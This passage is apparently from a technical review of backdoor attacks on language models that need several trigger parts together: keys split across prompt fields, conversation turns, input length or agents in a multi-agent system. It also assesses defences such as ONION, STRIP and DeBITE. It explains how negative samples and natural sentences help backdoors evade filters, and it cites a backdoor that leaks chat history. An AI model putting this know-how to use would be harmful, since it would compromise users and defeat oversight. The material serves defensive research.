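| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.84% | 30.09% | 94.66% | 94.91% |

A natural phrase worked about as well as the cruder trigger once 200 poisoned samples made up 20% of the fine-tuning data. The comparison covers five attacks but no untampered model, and a normal model asked about fast food may well mention McDonald's. With ten poisoned samples, all five attacks scored between 30 and 37% on Qwen, and ordinary recommendations could account for part of that. The rise to about 95% is harder to explain without the poisoning.

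### Who can activate the backdoor?

Anyone who learns the words of a combination trigger, including through a leak, can activate the backdoor by typing a sentence that contains them. The attacker can write such sentences by hand or tell someone else the words. A defender who guesses the words can confirm the guess in seconds.

An attacker needs access to the generator to use a backdoor that responds to patterns in its output. In Li and colleagues' attack, any sentence from the generator can activate the backdoor. PPLM took about nine seconds to produce each sentence on a single graphics card of the time. The input-unique attack is more restrictive because the attacker needs the adjusted copy of GPT-2 and must run it on each text, so someone who intercepts a triggered review can't simply move its last sentence to another review.

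This control depends on how private the generator is. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that paraphrasing by a specific model can act as a trigger. If that model is popular and public, people who use it to polish their writing might activate the backdoor without knowing it exists. An attacker could avoid this with a private generator, but would then have to keep it unchanged for as long as the backdoor is in use.

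Activating the backdoor may also not require the generator. If the model has learned to respond to any bland second sentence, it would respond to one written by a person. Li and colleagues used human sentences to train a separate backdoor, so their experiment doesn't test this. A direct test would give human-written continuations to a model whose backdoor was trained on generated ones.

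## What happens when the parts are spread over prompts, turns or agents?

TrojanLM and SOS put all their trigger words in one text, but larger systems have more places to put them. A prompt often has an instruction and a separate text to work on, a conversation has turns, and some products pass a request between several models. Since 2023, researchers have put one part of the trigger, called a key, in each of these places. The model may have to learn both which keys it needs and where they belong, and a filter that checks only one place never receives the whole trigger.

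### One key in the instruction and one in the input

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, split the trigger between the two fields of a prompt. The instruction field holds the task, such as "Detect the sentiment of the sentence", and the input field holds the sentence. In one of their tests, a model sorts messages into six emotions. The word "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the input together make it answer "joy". The attacker is a supplier and controls all of the training, which looks for the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

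E_clean[L(M(w, p), s)] + E_poisoned[L(M(w, p₊), s₊)] + E_negative[L(M(w, p₋), s)].

Here p is a prompt, s is its correct answer, and L measures how far the model's answer M(w, p) is from the desired answer. E is the average over a set of examples. The prompt p₊ has both keys in their proper places and is paired with the attacker's answer s₊. The prompt p₋ has a missing or misplaced key and is paired with its correct answer, so the third term grows when the backdoor activates on p₋.

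People can write either key in either field, so negative samples that contain one key in its own field don't cover every partial trigger. Each key can be absent, in the instruction or in the input, which gives nine arrangements. Excluding the clean prompt and the full trigger leaves seven. Huang and colleagues tested all seven on LLaMA-7B with 10% poisoned samples. The table shows how often each arrangement activated the backdoor. "Two kinds" means negative samples like those in the first two rows, and "five kinds" means those in the first five.

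| Where the keys are | No negative samples | Two kinds | Five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "instantly" in the instruction | 1.86% | 2.37% | 1.42% |
| "frankly" in the input | 99.96% | 2.61% | 1.66% |
| Both in the instruction | 95.22% | 44.25% | 1.42% |
| Both in the input | 100.00% | 22.62% | 1.74% |
| Both, but swapped | 93.95% | 3.01% | 1.23% |
| "frankly" in the instruction | 93.83% | 3.04% | 1.42% |
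| "instantly" in the input | 2.06% | 2.33% | 1.15% |

Without negative samples, the model learned a one-word trigger. The backdoor fired on nearly every prompt that contained "frankly" in either field, and on almost no others.

Two kinds of negative sample stopped single keys from working. The model still often fired when both words were in the same field, although that arrangement never appeared in training. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model isn't very sensitive to the position of the keys. But the middle column suggests that position mattered somewhat. The rate was close to the 2 to 3% of a clean model when the words were swapped, which puts both in the wrong field, whereas sharing a field leaves one in the right place. The model required both words to be in the right fields only after it was trained on misplaced keys.

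The split also changes who can set off the backdoor. In many applications, a developer writes the instruction once and users supply only the input. If the developer's wording happens to include "instantly", every request contains the first key, and any user who writes "frankly" activates the backdoor. If it doesn't, users who control only the input can't activate it. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this deliberately, for example by making "Siri" or "Alexa" the instruction key so that the backdoor works only inside a voice assistant.

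### How much data does the split trigger need?

Each cell in the next table gives the attack success rate on the emotion task, followed by the highest of the seven false triggered rates. All these models had the five kinds of negative sample.

| Poisoned samples | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.10% / 16.73% | 70.00% / 24.40% | 50.77% / 39.38% |
| 3% | 100.00% / 2.06% | 89.90% / 3.56% | 96.53% / 2.93% |
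| 5% | 98.30% / 0.71% | 99.97% / 1.50% | 50.27% / 0.87% |
| 10% | 99.93% / 1.74% | 98.17% / 2.69% | 100.00% / 1.19% |

In the best-known result, with LLaMA-7B and a 3% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded every time and false triggered rates were at most 2.06%. A clean LLaMA-7B labeled 2.17% to 2.97% of the same texts, which contain only part of the trigger, as "joy", so there is no sign that the backdoor responded to parts of the trigger.

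At 1% the results were erratic, and one trigger word sometimes worked almost as well as both. The backdoor in LLaMA-30B fired on 39.38% of texts with only "frankly" in the input. With "instantly" also in the instruction, the attack success rate was 50.77%, but a clean model already answers "joy" on 16.07% of these fully triggered texts, presumably because "joy" is the correct label for most of those. If the backdoored model also gets these right, the backdoor fired on only about 41% of the rest, so adding "instantly" made almost no difference.

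Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models need more poisoned data, because results for the three model sizes stabilized at poisoning rates of about 3%, 5% and 10%, but the evidence is thin. The attack on LLaMA-30B succeeded 96.53% of the time at 3% poisoning but only 50.27% at 5%, and at 1% the attack was least successful on the smallest model. The paper describes repeating each evaluation three times but doesn't mention repeating the training, so one unlucky training run could explain the drop.

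Similar drops occurred in other models. BLOOM-7B fell from 94.47% to 76.70% when the poisoning rate rose from 3% to 5%, and all its false triggered rates fell too. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model trained on very few examples learns to fire on single keys, while one trained on somewhat more learns too much from the negative samples and starts to treat the keys as a signal not to fire. This is plausible because the training data contains five negative samples for every poisoned one.

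With as many negative samples of each kind as poisoned samples, the backdoor in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, activated on 3.44% of prompts that had only the instruction key. Halving the number of each kind of negative sample raised this to 35.11%.

The poisoning rates don't count these extra examples. The emotion task has 16,000 training texts, so a rate of 3% means 480 poisoned samples, but the attack also needs 2,400 negative ones. A supplier can add as many as it likes. A contributor to somebody else's training set would have to insert altered examples equal to 18% of the original data, although the negative samples have correct labels and might attract less attention.

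Huang and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about images. One key was a red square in the middle of the image, and the other was the word "perhaps" in the question. Because the keys are of different types, neither can be misplaced into the other's position, so two kinds of negative sample are enough. The square alone almost never activated the backdoor. With little poisoned data, "perhaps" alone activated it more than 60% of the time in some cases, but this fell below 10% when the poisoning rate reached 10%.

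More fields would make the attacker's task much harder. With three keys and three fields, each key has four options (absent, or in one of the fields), which gives 64 arrangements. The backdoor should not activate for 63 of them, including the clean prompt. Huang and colleagues expect their method to extend to three fields by treating two of them as a group, but they acknowledge that with many fields it would be difficult to prevent every false activation.

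### Keys in different turns of a conversation

A chat model normally receives the earlier turns of a conversation each time it answers. A key from the first turn is still in its input at the third, so the model can learn the combination much as it would in one long text. Each user message needs only one key, so it looks more natural.

In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) put one part of the trigger in each of two user turns and trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to refuse harmless requests once both parts had appeared. For the parts, they tried rare strings, strings found by an automatic search, and the names "John" and "Jeff" placed before the user's messages like speaker labels. With rare strings, poisoning 5% of the conversations gave an attack success rate above 99%. Their negative samples were conversations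 with only one part and an unchanged reply.

Tong and colleagues compare the design to secret sharing, a cryptographic method that splits a message into pieces and requires a minimum number of them to rebuild it. The comparison is loose, because secret sharing provably reveals nothing to anyone with too few pieces, while a model's response to one key depends on what it happened to learn. Tong and colleagues also found that it made no difference which turns contained the keys. This helps the attacker, who doesn't have to plan the conversation. In the Composite Backdoor Attack, responding to the keys regardless of their position was a fault that training had to remove.

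The keys can also be topics rather than fixed words. In *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, Hao, Yang and Lin (2024) trained chat models to refuse a harmful question about robbery but answer a harmful question about drugs later in the same conversation. In a second version, the model answered a harmful question about robbery after an innocent discussion of banks. The table gives the share of 100 test conversations in which the attack worked. The last column is for models that a user had trained further on helpful and harmless conversations.

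| Model and topics | Clean model | Backdoored model | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B, robbery and drugs | 18% | 76% | 65% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, banks and robbery | 8% | 86% | 69% |
| Vicuna-7B, robbery and drugs | 12% | 94% | 72% |
| Vicuna-7B, banks and robbery | 3% | 93% | 71% |

Each poisoned conversation partly serves as its own negative sample, because it contains a safe reply to the first topic before the harmful reply to the second. Hao and colleagues also added examples in which only one of the harmful topics appeared and the model refused. In both versions, the backdoored Vicuna refused 96% of harmful questions when only one trigger topic was present, compared with 94% for the clean model, so a tester who asked about one topic at a time would not notice the backdoor. These rates don't show what would happen if a different harmful topic followed robbery.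 A model that had learned to answer any second harmful question after the first might have the same refusal rates.

Related topics, like words from one scene, are more likely than unrelated ones to set off the backdoor by accident, because a user who asks about banks is more likely than most to ask about robbery next.

Further training weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. Hao and colleagues varied how much clean data the attacker and the user each used to train TinyLlama, and the attack still worked more than half the time when the user's training set was much larger than the attacker's. They suggest that the attacker had already trained the model on similar clean conversations, so the user's training changed little. Switching to clean data from a different source lowered the success rate slightly, but it stayed above 50%.

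Hao and colleagues found their larger model easier to attack, and argue that larger models memorise the backdoor better. Huang and colleagues found the opposite, and argue that larger models need more examples because they have more parameters to train. Neither comparison can settle the question, because Hao and colleagues compared only two models, which differ in more than size, and the LLaMA results vary too much to show a clear trend.

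More recent work has moved part of the trigger out of the user's messages. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) uses the number of the turn itself. The backdoor can activate at chosen turns whatever the user writes, or it can also require a condition on the current message. The combined rule is a product,

fires = (1 if the turn is on the attacker's list, otherwise 0) × (1 if the message meets the condition, otherwise 0),

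which is the same kind of joint term that a weighted sum of "Alice" and "Bob" lacks. Hao and colleagues had assumed that an attacker would leave the model's own earlier replies alone. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) drops that assumption and has the model write the trigger into one of its answers, which then becomes part of the input for later turns. A filter on the user's messages can't find it there.

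### A word and a minimum length

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as a trigger. Language models receive information about each token's position so that they can take token order into account, and this information also reveals how long the text is. In tests where length was the only trigger, backdoors worked almost every time in models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and model size had no clear effect.

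To check what the model was responding to, Wen and colleagues took a model whose backdoor fires on texts of 90 tokens or more and gave it texts of 30 to 60 tokens. They multiplied the position numbers so that the tokens appeared further apart. With unchanged positions, the model gave the target label to 24.2% of these texts, which is about how often that label was correct. Doubling the positions raised this to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. Tripling makes even a 30-token text span about 90 positions, so the result fits the threshold well. Adding 40 or 80 to every position number made no difference.

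They then combined length with a content key. The input had to start with "cf" and also reach the minimum length. Training covered all four cases:

| | Below the minimum length | At or above the minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| No "cf" | normal output | normal output |
| Starts with "cf" | normal output | target output |

With 300 examples each of the two partial triggers and the full trigger, plus 3,000 clean samples, the backdoor still began to activate when "cf" appeared in texts that were too short. Including the right kinds of negative samples was therefore not enough. The string was an easier cue than length because it is either present or absent, whereas length varies gradually, and the model can barely distinguish a text one token short of the minimum from one that reaches it.

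Wen and colleagues fixed this by training more often on negative samples near the minimum length. The backdoor then stayed close to the clean model's rate below the minimum, even with "cf" present, and activated reliably above it. They published this result as curves without exact rates. In their tests with length alone, the same method made the boundary sharper but lowered the highest success rate, so there may be a tradeoff between precision and success rate.

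Requiring a minimum length does little to prevent accidental activation. If a fifth of all inputs are long enough, the requirement reduces accidents by a factor of five at most, and by less for a common word that can appear anywhere, because long texts contain more words. With "cf", accidents were already rare. Ordinary conversations can also reach the required length as they continue. In another test, the attacker wanted ordinary users to set off a backdoor that had no content key and tried to send the chat history to an outside address. It produced a correct leak in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and 75% of those of at least 700.

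### Keys that meet in a system of agents

*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies a combination that needs no poisoned training. In the simulated systems, one program splits a user's request into parts and sends each part to a specialised agent, a language model with its own fixed prompt and sometimes access to tools. One agent might look up flights and another account details. The attacker puts a key in the user's request and hides text in one agent's fixed prompt. The key and the hidden text are each meant to look harmless, and the harmful behaviour should appear only when the part of the request with the key reaches the agent with the hidden text.

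Nobody has changed the model's weights here, so this isn't a backdoor in the sense used so far. Scanning the model would find nothing, and retraining it wouldn't address the cause, but replacing the altered prompt would end the attack. Both parts are also needed for a different reason. A backdoored model has to learn from negative samples that one key isn't enough, whereas here the key alone has little effect because the text that gives it a meaning is missing.

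Success depends on two events, so its probability is roughly

P(the key reaches the altered agent) × P(the hidden text works once it does).

Arif and colleagues tested requests with neither part, only the key, only the hidden text, and both. With both parts, the attack worked in about a quarter to a third of runs on average. After they adjusted the routing and where the two parts were placed, it worked in roughly three-fifths. The pattern was similar for larger models, including GPT-5-mini.

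Arif and colleagues' simulation gives the attacker an advantage, because the adjustment includes a number that directly raises the chance of the key reaching the altered agent. They say this number represents how wording influences a real routing program, but they didn't test one, and a real attacker might have much less influence. Success also meant only that the agent printed an agreed marker, which is easier to count than real harm.

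The hidden text is less certain to be harmless alone. Arif and colleagues say that either part alone causes close to zero activation, and they found rates of a few percent in one check. But their main results after adjustment appear to include settings where the hidden text alone caused activation in up to half of the runs. If so, the key added less in those settings than the word "conjunctive" implies, and someone testing the altered agent could have noticed a problem without knowing the key.

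### What can a check of one part see?

Suppose a defender knows both keys of a Composite Backdoor Attack. Out of 10 million prompts, 100 are attacks, and each key appears by chance in one innocent prompt in 1,000. A filter that checks only the instructions would flag about 10,100 prompts, of which 1% would be attacks. A filter that checks both fields and requires both keys would flag about 110, of which 91% would be attacks. The instruction-only filter fails even if it detects its key perfectly, because a common word in one field is very weak evidence of an attack.

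A defender who doesn't know the keys has to look for something unusual. Huang and colleagues measured how much their keys raised a prompt's perplexity and compared this with the increase from putting both keys in the same field. These are the increases for the emotion task.

| Where the keys are | Instruction alone | Input alone | Whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each field | 505 | 572 | 27 |
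| Both in the instruction | 1,601 | 0 | 31 |
| Both in the input | 0 | 1,294 | 22 |

Spreading the keys clearly helps against a check of each field, since neither field changes as much as one that holds both. The advantage disappears when the whole prompt is checked, and on this task spreading the keys is slightly worse than putting both in the input. Huang and colleagues still conclude that their attack is generally stealthier under any checking method, which these figures don't support. The increases are much larger for single fields than for the whole prompt, probably in part because one odd word matters more in a very short instruction. So reading everything together isn't automatically better at finding odd words, though it has the advantage that it can recognise a combination.

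The checks in the multi-agent study were guard models, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Most caught some of the unadjusted attacks, and the larger ones did best. After Arif and colleagues adjusted the attack, detection fell sharply, and the smaller guards caught almost nothing. Limiting each agent's tools and showing it only its own part of the request reduced the attack's success but didn't stop it. Arif and colleagues suggest tracking where each piece of text came from and which agents it passed through, so that a guard could judge the pieces together, but they didn't test this.

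*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* describes planting several triggers in one model, such as "James Bond" and "Paris France", each of which works without the other. A filter that reads only one field can therefore still see a complete trigger. However, finding one trigger doesn't reveal how many more there are, and blocking "James Bond" would leave "Paris France" working. With a combination trigger, reliably blocking either key would disable the backdoor, provided that the model has really learned to need both.

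## Why does checking a text word by word miss the combination?

Word-by-word checks can miss a combination trigger even when they cover the whole text. They score each word separately, by how odd it looks in its place, how much it affects the model's answer, or how often it appears with a label in the training data. "Friends", "cinema" and "weekend" can pass all of these checks, both because the sentence around them is natural and because the trigger requires all three words. This requirement also has a drawback for the attacker, because losing any one word disables the trigger.

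### Deleting each word and measuring perplexity

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed a filter that cleans each text before the model reads it. GPT-2 first calculates the perplexity of the whole text, p₀. The filter then deletes word i, calculates the new perplexity pᵢ, and gives the word a suspicion score:

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.

A high score means the text reads more smoothly without the word. The filter scores every word, removes the words that score above a threshold, and passes the rest of the text to the model.

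In one film review, the filter removed the trigger "tq", which scored 211.49, but also the innocent word "Jagger", which scored 85.85. In two other reviews, the innocent word "soccer" scored 86.90 and the trigger "mb" scored 86.88, so any threshold that removed "mb" would also remove "soccer". Still, deleting a few innocent words lowered clean accuracy by only about one percentage point on average.

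The table gives attack success rates on BERT for short film reviews, before and after filtering.

| Trigger | Before ONION | After ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 40.3% |
| Medium-frequency word | 99.96% | 32.9% |
| High-frequency word | 93.3% | 38.6% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 75.6% |

Replacing a rare trigger word such as "cf" with a common one did not make it any safer from this filter, because a common word inserted at random still disrupts the sentence. The fixed sentence worked much better against the filter. Its words fit together, so each one stands out less, and a backdoor that also activates on part of the sentence can still work after the filter removes a few words.

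For the rare-word trigger, Qi and colleagues also compared texts from which ONION had removed the trigger word with texts that kept it. The attack worked on every text that kept the word, however many other words ONION had deleted, and on 18.12% of those that lost it. ONION removed the trigger word from about 76% of texts. If it removed each word of a scattered three-word combination equally often and independently, all three would survive in only 1.4% of texts, compared with 24% for a single word. Requiring several words therefore makes an attack easier for ONION to stop, unless something else hides the words.

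A sentence written to fit the text can hide them. Qi and colleagues conceded in 2020 that ONION would struggle with context-aware sentences.

### What the perplexity bound guarantees

Yang and colleagues proved a result about why deletion exposes rare words. Suppose a text T has m words, and the filter deletes a word w that stands between u and v. For a simple language model that predicts each word only from the one before it,

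PPL(T without w) ≤ C × [f(w) ÷ p(u, v)]^(1/(m−1)) × PPL(T)^(m/(m−1)).

Here PPL is perplexity, f(w) is the frequency of w in the language model's training text, and p(u, v) is the frequency of u followed directly by v. C depends on the size of the training text and is very close to 1.

The proof compares the probabilities of w after u and of v after w with the probability of v after u, which replaces them both. It uses the fact that a pair of words can't be more common than either word in it.

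Treating C as 1 and rearranging gives a simpler condition. Deleting w must lower the perplexity if

f(w) × PPL(T) < p(u, v).

Suppose the text has a perplexity of 50, "cf" makes up one word in 10 million, and the two words around it form one pair in 100,000. The left side is then 5 in a million and the right side is 10 in a million, so removing "cf" must lower the perplexity. If the inserted word is instead "cinema" and makes up one word in 50,000, the guarantee holds only if its neighbours form more than one pair in 1,000. Very few pairs are that common.

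Yang and colleagues further conclude that deleting an arbitrarily inserted common word also lowers perplexity a lot, and that deleting a normal word doesn't. The bound supports neither conclusion very well. It rarely guarantees a drop in perplexity for common words, and because it is only an upper limit, it can't show that perplexity stays high after a normal word is deleted. Experiments, such as ONION's results with common words, are better evidence for both.

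The exponent 1/(m−1) also shrinks the effect of any one word as the text gets longer. A fixed threshold that works for tweets may therefore miss the same trigger in a long review. Yang and colleagues avoid this by ranking the words within each text.

### How often does the filter flag a trigger word?

Yang and colleagues measure the detection success rate, the share of triggered texts in which their perplexity check flags the trigger. The check flags a tenth of the words in each text. For SOS, flagging any one of the trigger words counts as a success. For a fixed sentence, the check has to flag more than half of its words, because deleting only a few wouldn't disable the backdoor.

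| Dataset | Rare word | Fixed sentence | SOS, three words | SOS, four words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.96% | 0.04% | 1.00% | 1.28% |
| Amazon | 99.48% | 0.02% | 0.16% | 1.50% |
| Yelp | 98.28% | 0.01% | 6.68% | 8.48% |
| Twitter | 69.60% | 0.00% | 0.09% | 0.21% |
| Jigsaw | 70.36% | 1.16% | 1.92% | 2.30% |

The SOS rates are even lower than chance. A filter that flagged a tenth of the words at random would catch at least one of three trigger words about 27% of the time. On IMDB the perplexity filter caught at least one only 1% of the time, so it flagged trigger words less often than ordinary ones. This makes sense because the trigger words are part of a grammatical sentence. Deleting "cinema" from "at a nearby cinema last weekend" leaves a broken phrase, which usually raises perplexity.

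The SOS figures therefore measure how well a natural sentence hides its words. They provide little evidence about combinations themselves, because Yang and colleagues did not report a detection rate for three scattered words, which would have separated the effect of the sentence from that of the combination.

The fixed-sentence figures are even less informative. The filter flags a tenth of the words in every text, clean or not. A tweet in the test set averages 17 words and the trigger sentence has ten, so the filter can flag only two or three words of a typical triggered tweet. Success requires flagging at least six, so the 0.00% for Twitter was almost guaranteed. The measure also leaves out the effect on innocent users, who have words flagged in their clean texts.

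### Filters on prompts with two keys

Huang and colleagues ran the ONION filter on their Composite Backdoor Attack, which needs one key in the instruction and another in the input. They put the instruction key second in the instruction and the input key first in the input. ONION removed none of the instruction keys and 12.10% of the input keys. Since losing either key should disable the backdoor, the filter would have stopped roughly one attack in eight.

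They explain this by saying that the keys change perplexity very little. Yet putting the keys at the end of each field raised perplexity in the emotion task by more than 500 in both. The position probably mattered more than the choice of words. "Instantly" and "frankly" are adverbs that can open a sentence or stand near a verb, so an attacker who types the prompt can put them where they read best.

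In a later test, described in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same two keys at random positions and poisoned 1% of the training data of models with about 7 billion parameters. After ONION filtering, the attack succeeded on 25.75 to 49.63% of news items and 1.60 to 50.20% of questions from a classification dataset. These rates don't show how much ONION helped, because the attack may have been weak before filtering. At the same 1% poisoning rate, Huang and colleagues got a success rate of only 28.10% on LLaMA-7B without any filter.

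Perplexity depends only on the text, but a filter could instead identify the words the suspect model relies on. *IMBERT* (2023) describes a defence that scores each token by its attention or by its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change to the token would affect the output. The defence then masks or deletes the highest-scoring tokens. Huang and colleagues tried the attention version on the emotion task with 10% of samples poisoned, and their attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model they tested.

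*IMBERT* was built mainly for triggers that an attacker inserts into a text, and both keys are of that type, so something else must explain the failure. Huang and colleagues suspect that the link between input words and answer is less direct in a model trained to predict the next word than in an ordinary classifier. An attention filter may work better against SOS on BERT, where attention concentrated on "friends" once all three words were present. Deleting that one word would disable the trigger. Yang and colleagues suggested treating extreme attention as a warning sign but left the test for later work.

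### Mixing the text with a clean one

STRIP, a defence first used for images, looks for a trigger strong enough to dominate whatever surrounds it. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to text and tested it on TrojanLM:

1. Delete each word of the suspect text with a probability of one half.
2. Cut what remains into three to five pieces, and insert them in order into a clean text.
3. Give the mixture to the model and measure the entropy of its prediction, which is low when the model is sure of its answer and high when it is undecided.
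4. Flag the suspect text if the entropy is below a threshold.

The model's prediction should be fairly uncertain for a mixture of two ordinary texts, but confident if a trigger survives the mixing. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 5% of clean texts. The table shows the share of triggered comments the test caught when the trigger words were in a generated sentence and when they were scattered at random.

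| Model and trigger | Sentence, non-toxic | Sentence, toxic | Scattered, non-toxic | Scattered, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, one noun | 43.5% | 5.5% | 90.3% | 65.8% |
| BERT, noun and verb | 44.1% | 58.8% | 91.9% | 76.5% |
| BERT, noun and adjective | 55.8% | 70.9% | 95.0% | 80.5% |
| XLNet, one noun | 52.0% | 58.8% | 66.5% | 52.3% |
| XLNet, noun and verb | 39.3% | 46.0% | 58.5% | 21.8% |
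| XLNet, noun and adjective | 67.0% | 47.7% | 46.8% | 21.2% |

On BERT, the generated sentence made triggers harder to catch in every case, but requiring two words did not. For toxic comments, the test caught 5.5% of texts with a single noun and 58.8% or 70.9% of those with a pair. On XLNet, pairs were harder to catch in most cases, so combinations are not consistently harder or easier for this test to catch.

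The BERT result is surprising because step 1 should favour an attacker who uses a pair. A single trigger word survives the deletions half of the time, while both words of a pair survive only a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher detection rates to the more complicated trigger pattern, but don't explain how it would lower the entropy. Negative samples may be part of the reason, because they train the model to give a definite, correct answer when only one trigger word is present. The model might therefore still be confident after one word of the pair is deleted, and STRIP measures confidence regardless of the label. Comparing the entropy of models trained with and without negative samples would test this.

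Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on their own attack, which targets models that answer questions about images. They blended each suspect picture with 100 clean ones and looked for answers that stayed the same. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of clean inputs, the test caught fewer than 30% of the triggered ones. The answers to clean inputs often stayed the same too, because they also depend on the question, which the test didn't change.

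### What single-word counts show in the training data

A defender who has the training data can look for words that appear too often with one label. Negative samples weaken this signal. Suppose a training set has 10,000 texts with the target label and 10,000 with another label, and none contains "friends", "cinema" or "weekend". An attacker uses the SOS recipe with rates of 10% to add altered copies of some of these texts. The attacker adds 1,000 poisoned samples with all three words and the target label. For each of the three pairs of words, the attacker also adds 1,000 negative samples with the target label and 1,000 with the other label.

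"Friends" then appears in all the poisoned samples and in the negative samples for two of the pairs.

| Words in the text | Target label | Other label | Share with target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "friends" | 3,000 | 2,000 | 60% |
| "friends" and "cinema" | 2,000 | 1,000 | 67% |
| all three | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |

The negative samples lower all three shares from 100%, so "friends" by itself looks like a word people use slightly more in good reviews than in bad ones.

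The count is still far from what chance would produce. Yan, Gupta and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, measure such a skew with a z-score:

z = (share of the word's texts with the label − share of all texts with the label) ÷ √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n),

where p₀ is the share of all texts with the label and n is the number of texts that contain the word. Their defence, DeBITE, calculates this for every word and label, and removes words that score above 3 from the training set. In the example, 14,000 of the 27,000 texts have the target label. "Friends" scores about 11.5, the pair about 16, and the triple about 30, so DeBITE would remove all three words even though it never looks at a combination.

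The signal can disappear when the attack is smaller and the words are common. Suppose the attacker uses rates of 1% instead of 10%, and 1,000 of the original texts already mention friends, evenly split between the labels. "Friends" then appears with the target label in 800 of 1,500 texts, or 53%, and scores about 2.4, below the threshold. The triple still scores near 10, as long as ordinary texts don't contain it.

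Checking combinations directly would find the triple, but it would also raise many false alarms. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs. If 1% of them occur often enough to test, roughly 12,000 would exceed a threshold of 3 by chance alone. Many others would exceed it because their words naturally occur together, as "truly" and "dreadful" do in bad reviews.

Yan and colleagues built DeBITE, a defence that removes suspicious words, to counter their own attack. The attack raises the frequency of many common words, such as "just" and "really", in texts that already have the target label. Each word adds a little evidence for that label, and a triggered text contains several. Unlike a combination trigger, the attack does not require any particular word. With 5% of a film-review dataset poisoned, it succeeded 66.2% of the time. DeBITE lowered this to 56.7%, ONION to 60.3% and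 STRIP to 62.9%. Removing suspicious words therefore left most of the attack working, even though the attack relied on single-word counts. Yan and colleagues did not test DeBITE on a trigger that needs all of its words. Such a trigger might be easier to disable, since the defence would have to remove only one of them.

A training-data filter can also work without examining the words in the input. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025), Liu and colleagues look for poisoned training samples by their responses, which they describe as unusually similar to one another. They report that the method also works on combination triggers. Negative samples don't hide this pattern, because they keep their varied, correct responses.

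Training-data defences don't help when the attacker supplies a finished model, as in SOS, the Composite Backdoor Attack and the main version of TrojanLM, because only the attacker sees the poisoned data. Huang and colleagues left out these defences for this reason.

### Removing a word tells more than adding one

A defender with access to the model can change a single word and see whether the answer changes. For a combination trigger, the result depends heavily on whether the defender adds or removes the word.

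| Trigger | Add one trigger word to a clean text | Remove one trigger word from a triggered text |
|---|---|---|
| One word | backdoor fires | backdoor stops |
| Several words, any of which suffices | backdoor fires | backdoor still fires if another is present |
| Several words, all required | nothing happens | backdoor stops |

The test that exposed rare trigger words adds each word of the vocabulary, one at a time, to clean texts. In the version that *WeDef* (2022) describes, a word counts as a trigger if it flips more than 90% of the labels of 100 clean texts. This would have exposed "frankly" in the composite attack trained without negative samples, but it would find nothing in a well-trained SOS model, because each insertion leaves at least two of the trigger words missing.

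Deleting one word at a time works because a triggered text already contains the full combination. In a triggered review of 240 words, the defender needs 240 deletions, and deleting any one of "friends", "cinema" or "weekend" should restore the original label. To check that these words form a trigger, the defender can add all three to 100 clean reviews and see whether nearly all of the labels flip.

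The defender needs a triggered text to start with, and attacks may be very rare. Deleting a word also flips the label of some innocent texts. The label of a lukewarm review may depend on one word, such as "not", so a flip justifies a closer look but doesn't prove a backdoor. *WeDef* describes an earlier defence, BFClass, that reduces the work by first having another language model pick out suspicious words. BFClass then compares the prediction with and without each of those words. The language model may not pick out a trigger word that fits its sentence, in which case BFClass never tests it.

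*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains RAP, a test that adds a special word to a text without trying to guess the trigger. The word is prepared so that it sharply lowers the model's confidence on clean texts. If adding it hardly changes the prediction, the text is suspicious, because a trigger may be keeping the prediction from changing. This could in principle work for a combination, since all of its words are still present during the test. Against Yan and colleagues' attack, which uses many weak trigger words, RAP lowered the success rate only from 66.2% to 63.2%.

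### Breaking the combination without finding it

A defender can use the weakness to removal without knowing which texts are triggered. Sagar and colleagues changed words at random in every input, in the 2022 experiment whose results closely matched the loss of one of three required words. If each trigger word changes with probability q, the full combination survives with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

for a trigger of n words. With 30% of the words changed, the 34% for three words falls to 17% for five, while a one-word trigger survives 70% of the time. Each word that an attacker adds to avoid accidental activation therefore makes the attack easier to break.

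The table compares the defences on toxic comments. The times are for 5,000 texts.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.18% | 82.44% | none |
| ONION | 67.76% | 68.91% | 32 minutes |
| Replace words with synonyms | 26.95% | 80.23% | 18 seconds |
| Synonyms of the same part of speech | 22.68% | 81.54% | 25 minutes |
| Let BERT fill in words | 34.76% | 81.19% | 37 minutes |
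| Delete a letter from words | 34.05% | 80.35% | 7 seconds |
| Translate into German and back | 43.43% | 79.88% | 142 minutes |

Deleting letters at random worked better than ONION's search for odd words and took a few seconds. Translation was the slowest method and stopped fewer attacks than the random changes, probably because translating a text into German and back often leaves words like "comments" unchanged.

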